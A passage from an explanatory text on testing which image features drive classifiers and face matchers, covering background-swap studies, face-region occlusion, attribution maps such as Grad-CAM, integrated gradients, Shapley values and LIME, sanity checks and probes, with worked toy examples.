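The first network's accuracy fell by 19.9 points with backgrounds of the wrong class, but 13.9 of those points were lost even with backgrounds of the right class. Without the same-class pictures, the whole drop could easily be blamed on the wrong background. The two networks were almost equally accurate on the original photographs, but the second depended more than twice as much on the background's class. Across all the networks tested, the difference in accuracy between right-class and wrong-class backgrounds was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 after training on the nine classes. The researchers could not explain why ImageNet training helped. Neither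 finer classes nor more pictures of the same classes reduced the difference by much.

The researchers also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background led a network to report the background's class. A modest average can therefore hide large effects in particular pictures. Because the researchers picked the backgrounds for their effect, the figure does not measure how often the network would fail in ordinary use.

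### Tests on newer models

Backgrounds still affect recent image models. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto backgrounds that were less and less related to them, and tested 35 models. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 percentage points between the most and the least related backgrounds. Both sets of images contained pasted objects, so the editing alone cannot explain the fall. When the object was removed and the hole filled in, six representative models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, choosing from 1,000 possible answers.

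The researchers measured how related two classes are by comparing their weights in the final layers of ten trained classifiers. When they used distances based on word meanings or a taxonomy instead, the curves had a different shape. The steady decline in accuracy therefore holds for classes that image classifiers treat as similar, which may not be the ones a person would group together. For a minority of backgrounds, more often scenes with human surroundings, accuracy rose as the object became less related to the background.

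Swapping part of a picture can also show which of two conflicting features an answer follows. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) used pictures in which a person from one video appeared against the background of another. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions, had to choose among 400 actions. It chose the person's action in 4.32% of cases and the background's action in 15.07%. With backgrounds from weather forecasts, it chose "presenting weather forecast" 89.09% of the time. CLIP received only the middle frame of each video, which may not show the action clearly, so the test probably favored the background.

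*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested models that answer written questions about pictures, using altered images of familiar things, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe or a dog with a fifth leg. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly but averaged 17.05% on the altered ones. In 75.70% of cases, they gave the answer that would have been right for the familiar version. Masking out the background raised accuracy by 21.09 percentage points, which suggests that the surroundings helped trigger the familiar answer, though counting may also be easier in a plainer picture.

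*When VLMs Trust Context* (2026) used 150 pairs of pictures in which the pixels of a piece of text stayed identical while the scene around it changed. The rate at which GPT-5.2 rewrote the text instead of copying it differed by 10 percentage points between the two scenes (confidence interval 4 to 16). The differences were smaller for six versions of another model, Qwen3-VL, and for three of them the interval included zero.

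These tests do not measure how common such errors are in ordinary use. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started with 11,225 questions that the model GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers selected errors that a misleading cue seemed to explain, such as an umbrella that could make a model report rain on a sunny day. The researchers generated ten pictures with each cue and ten without it. They kept a case only if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more, which left 124 cases. On the pictures with the cue, 15 models scored between 23.39% and 51.45%; random guessing would give 40.70%. But the researchers had chosen these cases because they were difficult. The 124 cases are about 1% of the original errors, although GPT-4o may have missed other such errors in the first selection.

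A drop in accuracy does not prove that the background caused the errors. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, used an image generator to place objects from 33 classes on 20 types of background. CLIP's accuracy was 23.78 points lower than on the original photographs, with hardly any loss for some classes and more than 50 points for others. The generator may account for some of this drop, because the original photographs were unedited. The researchers also analysed CounterAnimals, an earlier collection in which CLIP's lower accuracy on the "hard" pictures had been attributed to unusual backgrounds. They estimated that the background caused only 7.26% of the errors on the hard pictures and 6.23% on the easy ones. Most errors came from confusing similar classes, such as jaguars and cheetahs.

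### Covering parts of a face

For face matchers, testers can cover named parts of the face as well as the background. Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification*, divided each photograph into 13 regions, including the nose, the eyes, the cheeks and the background. They blackened the same region in both photographs of a pair and calculated

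ΔS = S − S′

where S is the cosine similarity of the original pair and S′ that of the blackened pair. If blackening both noses lowers the similarity from 0.60 to 0.52, ΔS is 0.08, and the noses made the two photographs more alike. A negative value means that the region made them less alike. Large regions tend to have larger effects, so the researchers gave them less weight.

Blackening a region in both photographs treats them equally, but the identical black patches might make the embeddings more similar. The method works best when both people face the camera in nearly the same pose, since otherwise the patches cover different areas.

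Because features can act together, Doh and colleagues also used a greedy search. It blackens the region whose removal lowers the similarity most, keeps it black, and repeats until the change becomes small. This can reveal combinations that single removals miss, but it would fail with rule C. Removing the face or the wall alone changes nothing, so the search would stop at the first step.

To rank the regions by overall importance, the researchers measured how much each one affected the embeddings of 200 photographs. They used two versions of FaceNet, a face recognition network, trained on different collections. A region labelled "B" came first in both. This is probably the background, which would seem to conflict with Borsukiewicz and colleagues' finding that the background contained only a small share of the important pixels in nine networks. However, hair and ears had no region of their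 own, so they may have counted as background. The ranking also measures changes in the embedding of one photograph, and a region can change an embedding a lot without making two photographs match.

As a check, the researchers copied a patch of one face into the other photograph. The similarity rose, and the method usually marked the copied area as similar, as it should. But its markings for some untouched areas changed too. Doh and colleagues suggest this happened because the patches overlapped several regions and the networks respond to the face as a whole. If so, no single number describes the effect of an eye, because that effect depends partly on the rest of the face.

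### Responding to the mask

A photograph with a black patch is unlike most training pictures, so the output may change because of the patch itself rather than what it covers. Doh and colleagues compared black, white and random-noise patches and found little difference between black and white, but somewhat more with noise. The agreement between black and white is only partly reassuring, since both are equally artificial.

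Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this problem can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained new networks from scratch on pictures altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53% on altered test pictures. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, and the original network had failed mainly because the pictures were unfamiliar.

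Hooker and colleagues turned this into a test for methods that rank pixels by importance, which they called "remove and retrain". The test replaces, in both the training and test pictures, the pixels that a method ranks highest, then trains new networks and measures how far accuracy falls. A steep fall means that the replaced pixels contained information that the rest of the picture lacked. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the test has a persistent bias related to how blurry the rankings are.

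Retraining cannot answer the officer's question because the new network is not the one that produced the match. Suppose the original network recognised people by the walls in their photos, although their faces would have been enough. A new network trained without the walls could learn to use the faces and be just as accurate. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluated network is a different one and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the same information is removed.

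Realistic replacements reduce the problem but can introduce new features. Xiao and colleagues made their background-only pictures by covering each object with strips of the surrounding background. They avoided using a neural network to fill the holes because it might learn to fill a gap in a flower with an insect. The size of the covered area could still reveal the object. A network trained only on cut-out objects classified about 23% of the background-only pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

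If researchers can access the network's internals, they can block part of the computation instead of changing the pixels. Agarwal and colleagues stopped CLIP from using chosen patches in any layer, then measured how far the similarity between picture and description fell. This avoids painting over patches, though CLIP may still behave unusually when part of its normal input is missing.

### Finding the smallest deciding set

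Testing every combination is practical only for a small number of regions. A tester can leave each of n regions alone or replace it, which gives 2ⁿ versions of the picture. Doh and colleagues used 13 regions, which give 8,192 versions. Testing them all would take about two minutes at the 15.4 milliseconds per face that Deng and colleagues reported. Dividing the usual crop into 49 squares of 16 by 16 pixels gives about 563 trillion versions, which would take roughly 275,000 years at the same speed.

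A more efficient method might find the important features without trying every combination. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) examines when such a method exists. It covers models whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, and compares single-layer networks with networks that have hidden layers of ReLU units.

| Question about an output | Single layer | With hidden layers |
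|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of inputs to change to get a different output? | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the output, whatever the others are? | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does a given set of inputs guarantee the output? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many combinations of the others give an output of 1? | #P-complete | #P-complete |

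"Polynomial time" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a method that always solves the problems with the other labels in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. They also believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Counting is hard for networks both with and without hidden layers, but a computer can efficiently approximate the count for a single layer. Researchers don't believe this is possible in general for networks with hidden layers.

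The first three questions are easy for a single layer because each input has a fixed contribution. A computer can rank the inputs by how strongly they support the current output and start at the top. In the earlier model with the score 0.9f + 0.2g − 0.5, the face ranks first. For the person in the office, changing only the face undoes the match, and as long as the face stays the same, the match holds whatever the other input is.

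Rule C has a hidden layer, but for inputs of 0 or 1 it gives the same answers as a single layer that reports a match when f + g − 0.5 is above 0, so ranking works here too. The face and the wall rank equally. For the same photograph, the smallest change that alters the output is to change both of them. But either one alone guarantees an output of 1, so there are two smallest deciding sets, one containing only the face and the other only the wall.

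No fixed ranking exists if a feature counts for a match in some photographs and against it in others. Suppose that a network outputs ReLU(f + g) − 2 × ReLU(f + g − 1), which is 1 if exactly one of the two features is present and 0 otherwise. Adding the wall then creates a match if the face is absent and undoes it if the face is present. A person can check every case with two features, but larger networks can contain very complicated logic. For inputs of 0 or 1, the unit ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x", and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes "x₁ and x₂". Barceló and colleagues use units like these to turn any logical formula into a network that computes it. Finding the inputs that decide the network's output can then be as hard as problems about logical formulas that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

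These results concern the worst case, and the networks that people train may be easier. They also do not measure how well a person can understand a model. Finding the smallest deciding set is NP-complete even for decision trees, although a small tree is easy to read. Naming the suspected features in advance avoids the search. With only the face and the wall, there are four combinations to test, but such a test can miss a third feature that nobody suspected, such as the colour of the light.

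## Maps of which pixels mattered

An attribution method assigns every pixel, or every small patch, a share in the output, so nobody has to guess beforehand which part of the picture mattered. Software then colours the picture according to these shares to produce an attribution map, also known as a saliency map. For the officer's match, the output is the similarity between the still and the gallery photograph. If the map were bright on the nose and dark on the wall, the match would seem to be based on the face.

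Whether that conclusion is justified depends on what a share means, and the common methods define it differently. Rule C from the toy network, which reports a match if the face or the usual wall is present, is small enough to compare them by hand. As a single formula, it is

C = 1 − ReLU(1 − f − g)

For the photograph of the person in the office, f, g and the output are all 1. Some of the methods also need values between 0 and 1, which one can picture as a partly faded face or wall.

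### Gradients and Grad-CAM

The plain gradient for an input xᵢ is ∂F/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output F changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other inputs stay the same. Backpropagation computes it for all pixels at once, much as it does for the weights during training. In a linear model, the gradient for an input is its weight. For rules A and B, the gradient matches the totals calculated earlier by multiplying along paths.

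In rule C, the sum inside the ReLU is −1 when the face and the wall are both present. Fading one of them slightly brings the sum a little closer to zero, but the ReLU still outputs 0 and C stays at 1. The gradient is therefore 0 for both, and the map is blank. Yet the match depends on them, because it disappears if both are missing.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use almost the same example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2 although the gradient at x = 2 is 0. They argue that every attribution method should satisfy a condition they call sensitivity. If a photograph differs from a reference input in only one feature, and the two outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero share. The gradient violates this condition because it describes only the effect of tiny changes, not of a large change such as replacing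 a wall.

Grad-CAM applies gradients to a late convolutional layer instead of the pixels. The activations of such a layer form a stack of grids, one for each kind of unit. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in *FaceX*, describe the calculation in two steps. The first finds the importance of each grid Aᵏ by averaging the gradient of the score l over all its positions, where Z is the number of positions:

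aₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂l/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The second adds up the grids in proportion to their importance and removes negative values:

map = ReLU(Σₖ aₖAᵏ)

Suppose a layer has two kinds of unit, with importances of 0.5 and −0.2. At a position over the face, their activations are 4 and 1, so the map's value is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. At a position over the wall, they are 1 and 3, which gives −0.1. The ReLU turns this into 0, so the map doesn't show regions that counted against the match.

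Grad-CAM assumes that the activations at one position describe that part of the picture, although units in late layers receive information from a much wider area. Its maps are also coarse. If a network halves the width and height of its grids four times, a crop of 112 by 112 pixels becomes a grid of 7 by 7. Each cell then covers 16 by 16 pixels, which can easily include both a cheek and the wall beside it. Sarridis and colleagues recommend enlarging the pictures, for example to 512 by 512 pixels, if the network accepts them. Grad-CAM does not apply to the toy network, which has no grids, but it has the same weakness as the gradient. If small changes in the activations do not affect the score, every aₖ is zero and the map is blank.

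### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues get around flat regions by comparing the photograph with a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features. For image networks they suggest a black picture. Their method, integrated gradients, fades the baseline x′ gradually into the photograph x and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

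α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. For rule C with the baseline (0, 0), the face and the wall both have the value α, so the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − 2α). The gradient for each feature is 1 up to α = 0.5 and 0 after that, which averages to 0.5. Each feature therefore gets (1 − 0) × 0.5 = 0.5.

The two shares add up to 1, which is the difference between the output for the photograph and the output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness and prove that integrated gradients always have it. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps.

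The choice of baseline can change the result. Suppose the baseline is (0, 1), the usual wall with no face in front of it. Rule C already outputs 1 there and still outputs 1 after the face appears, so there is no difference to divide and both shares are 0. With a black picture as the baseline, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for every pixel that is also black in the photograph, so a black wall would get no share however strongly the network relied on it.

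### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953. They add the features one at a time, record how much the output changes when each feature arrives, and average over all possible orders. If v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are present, and n is the number of features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

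where the sum runs over every set S that lacks i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Two features can be added in only two orders. In rule C with the baseline (0, 0), adding the face first raises the output from 0 to 1, while adding it after the wall changes nothing. The face's share is the average, (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, and the wall's is the same. With the baseline (0, 1), every version of the photograph has an output of 1, so both shares are 0 again.

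Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here but not in general. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight path between them, the first number is always the smaller one, so integrated gradients assign it the whole output of 1. The Shapley calculation changes the numbers from baseline to input one at a time. The output stays at 0 until the second change, so whichever number is changed second gets the credit. Averaging over both orders gives each number 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer their own method for deep networks but call the choice between these two answers "somewhat subjective".

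Shapley values also require a definition of an absent feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes several, two of which average over a collection of photographs. One fills in the missing features from photographs picked at random. The other uses only photographs that share the features still present, which avoids unrealistic combinations.

The earlier collection of 1,000 photographs, half of them of the person, shows how much this matters. With random replacement, rule A's average output for the person in the office is 1 when the face is present and 0.5 when it is absent, with or without the wall. The face therefore gets a share of 0.5 and the wall gets 0.

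With the other definition, the average output for the wall alone rises to 0.98, because 490 of the 500 photographs with that wall show the person. The shares become

face: ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.98) = 0.26

wall: ½(0.98 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.24

The wall now gets almost half the credit, although rule A never uses it. These shares describe how informative the wall is in the collection, so reading them as a description of the network would lead to the wrong conclusion.

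Exact Shapley values need an output for every set of features, so programs usually estimate them from a sample.

### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around one photograph. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the picture into patches of similar pixels, turn random selections of patches grey, and record the network's output for each version. They then look for a weighted sum L of the patches that makes the following error small:

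Σ π(z) (F(z) − L(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

Here F(z) is the network's output for version z, and D is the distance between that version and the original. The number σ sets how quickly a version's influence falls as D grows. To keep the result readable, LIME limits how many patches can have a nonzero share, and the researchers set this limit at ten for photographs.

If the photograph of the person in the office is divided into only two patches, the face and the wall, each can be visible or grey, which gives four versions. Rule C outputs 0 when both patches are grey and 1 otherwise. If all four versions count equally, the best-fitting weighted sum is 0.25 + 0.5f + 0.5g, where f and g are 1 when the face and the wall are visible and 0 when they are grey. This sum predicts 1.25 for the original photograph instead of 1, because no weighted sum can reproduce rule C exactly. If each grey patch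 cuts a version's influence to a quarter, the shares of the face and the wall fall from 0.5 to 0.2. As versions with grey patches count for even less, the shares approach 0, as with the gradient.

LIME and Shapley values need only a network's outputs, so a tester can use them on a face matcher whose weights are unavailable. Gradients, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients need the weights. However, LIME and Shapley values usually run the network on altered pictures, so they share the problem that a network may respond to the alteration itself. LIME is also limited by its use of patches. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that recognises old photographs by their sepia tone, which LIME could not explain by greying out any selection of patches.

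### Different rules, same map

A second rule, D = ReLU(f + g − 1), outputs a match only if the face and the wall are both present. The table gives each feature's share for the person in the office.

| Method | C, either is enough: face, wall | D, both are necessary: face, wall |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Shapley values from (0, 0) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
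| Either of these two from (0, 1) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| LIME, all versions equal | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| LIME, a quarter of the influence per grey patch | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.8 |

These figures are all correct. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while integrated gradients and Shapley values from (0, 0) take the difference in output between the photograph and one with neither feature, and divide it among the features. The officer wants to know whether the photograph would still match with a different wall. It would under rule C but not under rule D, yet the maps from (0, 0) are identical. The baseline (1, 0), which keeps the face but removes the usual wall, does distinguish the rules, because the wall's share is then 0 under C and 1 under D. But that calculation only compares two outputs, and the officer could make the same comparison by swapping the wall.

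*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result of this kind. It applies to methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on Shapley values. A method is linear if the shares for a sum of two networks are the sums of their separate shares. For example, C + D always equals f + g, whose shares are 1 and 1, and the two 0.5s in the table add up to 1 as required. For reasonably flexible classes of model, including neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves, in tasks such as finding out how the output responds to small changes and identifying misleading features.

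The theorem shows that completeness and linearity do not guarantee a useful answer, but it does not establish how often the methods fail on networks that people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first define exactly what they want to know. Running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs can then work better than a complex attribution method.

The methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same output was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that both explanations ranked the features in the same order. Sarpong and Commey argue that every method depends on assumptions, not that attribution is useless. They propose that researchers publish choices such as the baseline and the definition of absence along with each map.

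### Networks with random weights

A map can look convincing without reflecting anything the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, tests for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, in all layers at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in one layer while the others stay as trained. A network with only random weights has learned nothing, so if its map for a photograph looks the same as the trained network's, the map cannot be showing what the trained network learned.

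*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a second test, which uses a network trained on the original pictures with shuffled labels. This network's maps should also differ from those of the network trained with the correct labels. The researchers measured how similar the maps were as well as looking at them.

According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), maps of the plain gradient changed greatly when the network's weights were randomised, but maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed. Guided backpropagation discards all negative values as the gradient passes back through the network, and the textbook describes it as essentially an edge detector. A photograph of a dog has the same edges whatever the network has learned about dogs, so an outline of the dog in the map does not show that the network recognised it by its shape. Guided Grad-CAM,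 which multiplies this map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed the randomisation test.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenges this ranking of the methods. The study trained networks on pictures that combined two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps for the trained network looked clearly different from its maps for a network with random weights. The plain gradient also passed. Whether a method passes depends partly on the pictures and the task, so failing on ordinary photographs does not prove that its maps don't depend on the network.

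Passing the sanity check proves little either. The gradient's map for rule C would pass because it changes with the weights, but it is still blank for the person in the office. As *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* points out, nobody normally knows what the correct map looks like.

### Tests with a known answer

One way to test an explanation method is to apply it to a model that people can already read, so that the correct answer is known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten words for any review. LIME found more than 90% of these words on average. This is good evidence that LIME works on simple text classifiers, but a deep network combines its inputs in more complicated ways.

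*Explainable Face Recognition* (Williford, May and Byrne, 2020) tested attribution methods for face matchers on cases in which only one part of the face could matter. A program repainted one of eight regions at a time, such as the nose or the eyebrows, in 561 photographs of 95 people, producing lookalikes who differed from the original person only in that region. An attribution method then received two unaltered photographs of a person and one of the lookalike. It had to mark what made the first photograph match the second and not the third, and only the repainted region could be correct.

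Many of the changes were too subtle for the matchers to detect, so the researchers kept only the cases in which a given network reliably distinguished the person from the lookalike. For their ResNet-101 network, this left 543 of 3,648 cases. They then replaced the pixels a method had marked in the first photograph with pixels from its repainted version and checked whether the network now identified it as the lookalike. The researchers fixed the share of unaltered pixels that a method could mark by mistake, so it could not succeed by marking everything.

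The table shows how often the identity switched in ResNet-101. The first two columns of figures cover all eight regions, and the last two use the stricter limit.

| Method | All, 1% marked by mistake | All, 5% marked by mistake | Nose, 1% | Eyebrows, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISE | 43.8% | 81.6% | 69.1% | 72.3% |
| Subtree EBP | 27.4% | 79.2% | 74.0% | 6.5% |
| Truncated contrastive EBP | 16.7% | 58.2% | 24.7% | 6.6% |
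| Mean EBP | 14.3% | 62.6% | 20.8% | 1.0% |
| Contrastive EBP | 13.2% | 45.4% | 17.8% | 4.0% |

Excitation backpropagation (EBP) traces an output back through positive weights and activations. Williford and colleagues developed subtree EBP, which starts this trace from the hidden units that most affect the comparison, and DISE, which covers small areas of the picture and measures the effect. With the looser limit, both methods usually found enough of the right area. With the stricter limit, even DISE failed more than half the time. Subtree EBP did well on noses but very badly on eyebrows. The researchers attribute the eyebrow result to the network, because its hidden units do not represent eyebrows separately from eyes.

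This test is closer to the officer's problem than most, since it uses face matchers and concerns why one candidate matched better than another. But none of the eight regions was the background. DISE also covers only areas that EBP rates in the upper half, and Williford and colleagues say this practically excludes unimportant background. If a wall did matter but EBP rated it low, DISE would probably never cover it. So DISE, the best method in the test, could be a poor choice for finding a background cue.

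### Averaging over many pictures

Maps vary from picture to picture. Sarridis and colleagues show Grad-CAM maps from a network that had learned to predict gender from lipstick, and only some highlight the mouth. Their tool FaceX divides every picture into 19 regions, including hair, earrings and background, and averages the Grad-CAM values in each region over a collection of pictures. It also displays the patches with the highest values, because high values around the mouth do not show whether the network responds to lipstick or to a smile.

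To test FaceX, the researchers built biased networks. In the training pictures for one of them, 99% of the women wore lipstick and 99% of the men did not. Across 12 such networks, which predicted gender or age, the region with the planted cue had an average rank of 2.25. Lips ranked first in both lipstick experiments, but glasses ranked only sixth in the gender network and earrings fifth. When a network had two planted cues, the higher-ranked region averaged 1.25 and the other 6.67.

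A low rank could mean that FaceX missed the cue or that the network never used it, perhaps because another feature was easier to learn. Sarridis and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation assumes the network relied on the planted cue. Swapping the glasses in the test pictures could have shown whether it did. The experiments also planted no cues in the background and used no face matchers.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a tool that compares the maps of three networks. Suppose someone suspects that a network trained to recognise hair colour uses signs of gender. The first network is the one under suspicion, the second learned hair colour from a balanced set of pictures, and the third learned to recognise gender. For each network, OSCAR ranks the regions of every picture by importance and takes each region's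 median rank. It then removes from the first and third rankings whatever the second can account for, and correlates what remains. A high correlation means that the first network gives more importance than the second to the regions that reveal gender.

In the 10,000 pictures used to train the suspect network, every woman was blond and no man was, except for 25 women and 25 men. The correlations ranged from 0.85 to 0.97, depending on the type of network and how the pictures were divided into regions. In chest X-rays with a similar link between sex and fluid around the lungs, they ranged from 0.76 to 0.92. When the researchers increased the exceptions to 40% of the training pictures, the correlation dropped to around zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces.

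Achara and colleagues also tested whether the regions affected the output. Without retraining the networks, they reduced the influence of the suspicious regions on the final layer and increased that of the others. They then measured accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of gender and hair colour. In a ResNet-50, it rose from 20.8% to 74.8%, but averaged only 21.1% with shuffled versions of the same map. This is much stronger evidence than the correlation because it shows that the location of the regions affected the answers. In another type of network, accuracy rose less, from 17.2% to 38.0%. On the X-rays, one network improved from 25.9% to 30.3% and the other got slightly worse, possibly because the signs of sex are spread over much of the image.

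OSCAR requires roughly aligned pictures, labels for the suspected attribute, and a method that produces reliable maps. Like FaceX, it describes how a network behaves across a collection of pictures, but doesn't show the basis of a single match.

### What people conclude from the maps

In a well-known demonstration that maps can help people, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and used an existing image network to turn the photographs into features for a simple linear classifier. On 60 other photographs, the classifier labeled the animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and a husky otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

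The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers and no maps. The classifier got eight right, but it labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME maps and answered the questions again. Three independent evaluators judged whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible cue.

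| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The maps probably helped, because the change was large and the maps highlighted the snow. But no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without maps, and the two errors had already led 12 students to the right idea. The students also judged only a bad classifier. Trust would have fallen in the same way if maps made people suspicious of every classifier, so the experiment does not show that maps help people tell good classifiers from bad ones.

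Another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues does address this. They trained two classifiers to distinguish online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One learned from the original posts, in which words from the message headers gave away the answer. For example, "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The other learned from posts with many such words removed. The first classifier was more accurate on ordinary test posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages from elsewhere (57.3% against 69.0%).

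Amazon Mechanical Turk workers saw the most important words for both classifiers in a few posts and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. One hundred workers saw each type of explanation, and they were good at choosing the better classifier with every type, including a simple method that removes words one after another. In a follow-up, workers with no training in machine learning marked words that the bad classifier should not use. Retraining it without these words made it more accurate on the web pages. Ribeiro and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same collection without noticing the problem.

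These were easy cases, because anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism and that snow is not part of a wolf. A bright patch on a forehead is harder to interpret, since the network may be responding to the forehead's shape or to the light on it. Medical images can be harder still. Achara and colleagues note that networks can recognise a patient's sex in brain scans, although clinicians generally cannot say which features reveal it. A doctor who saw the right region highlighted would therefore have no reason to object.

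People can also overlook a new shortcut while guarding against a familiar one. Szandała and Maciejewski (2021), in *Automated Method for Evaluating Neural Network's Attention Focus*, repeated the husky experiment with 40 photographs each of wolves and huskies, making sure some of the wolves were not in snow. Grad-CAM maps highlighted bare trees and branches, which were common in the wolf photographs and missing from the husky ones. The researchers did not test whether removing the trees changed the answers.

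Szandała and Maciejewski did follow up another map with a direct test. For each ImageNet class, they calculated how much of the Grad-CAM importance fell inside a box that a separate program had drawn around the object. A low share often did not indicate a problem, as with seashores, which have no object to put in a box. The share was 11% for the black-and-gold garden spider, and the maps placed most of the importance on the web. The researchers then pasted a deer's head onto a picture of a spider's web. The network had classified each picture correctly on its own, but it classified the combination as a black-and-gold garden spider.

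## Examining what the hidden units represent

An attribution map shows where in the picture the network responded, but not what property it responded to. The hidden units may reveal more. Researchers with access to a network can record their activations for many photographs and look for patterns that correspond to features such as the face or the wall. They then have to find out whether the output depends on those patterns.

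### Probes

A probe is a simple model that predicts a feature from the activations of hidden units. To build one for the wall, a researcher collects photographs with and without it, runs them through the network, and records the activations in one layer. The researcher trains a weighted sum of these activations to predict whether the wall is there, while keeping the network's weights fixed. If the probe works on new photographs, the layer contains information about the wall. The probe has to be simple because a complicated one might compute the feature itself instead of detecting it in the layer.

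In the toy network, rule A reports a match if the face is present and ignores the wall. Its output is 0.5h1 + 0.5h2 − 0.5. Someone who wants to read the wall from the same hidden units can use the output weights of rule B:

0.5h1 − 0.5h2 + 0.5 = g

This probe is right for all four photographs, even though changing the wall never changes A's output. The wall's two effects on the output cancel only in the last step, after the point the probe reads from.

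A probe can therefore detect a feature perfectly even if the network doesn't use it. The same caution applies to the layers that Dawson and colleagues added to a face recognition network, which were in effect an elaborate probe.

### Eyeglasses in a face recognition network

Diniz and Schwartz (2021), in *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, looked for 40 attributes, such as eyeglasses and hats, in the hidden layers of face recognition networks. They trained six ResNet-50 networks to identify people, without attribute labels. They then trained a separate classifier for each attribute and layer, using 2,048 faces from another collection, CelebA, half of which had the attribute. Some layers have more than 800,000 activations, so the researchers first compressed the activations into eight numbers that separated faces with the attribute well from those without it.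 They also tested single hidden units.

The last column of the table gives the accuracy of the same networks after further training to predict the attributes directly.

| Attribute | Best layer | Best single unit | Network retrained for attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 98.3% | 96.1% | 99.5% |
| Hat | 97.5% | 96.3% | 98.9% |
| Male | 97.7% | 96.2% | 98.2% |
| Blurry picture | 83.4% | 69.8% | 95.2% |
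| Necklace | 62.7% | 54.7% | 86.2% |
| Average of all 40 | 83.1% | 77.4% | 90.2% |

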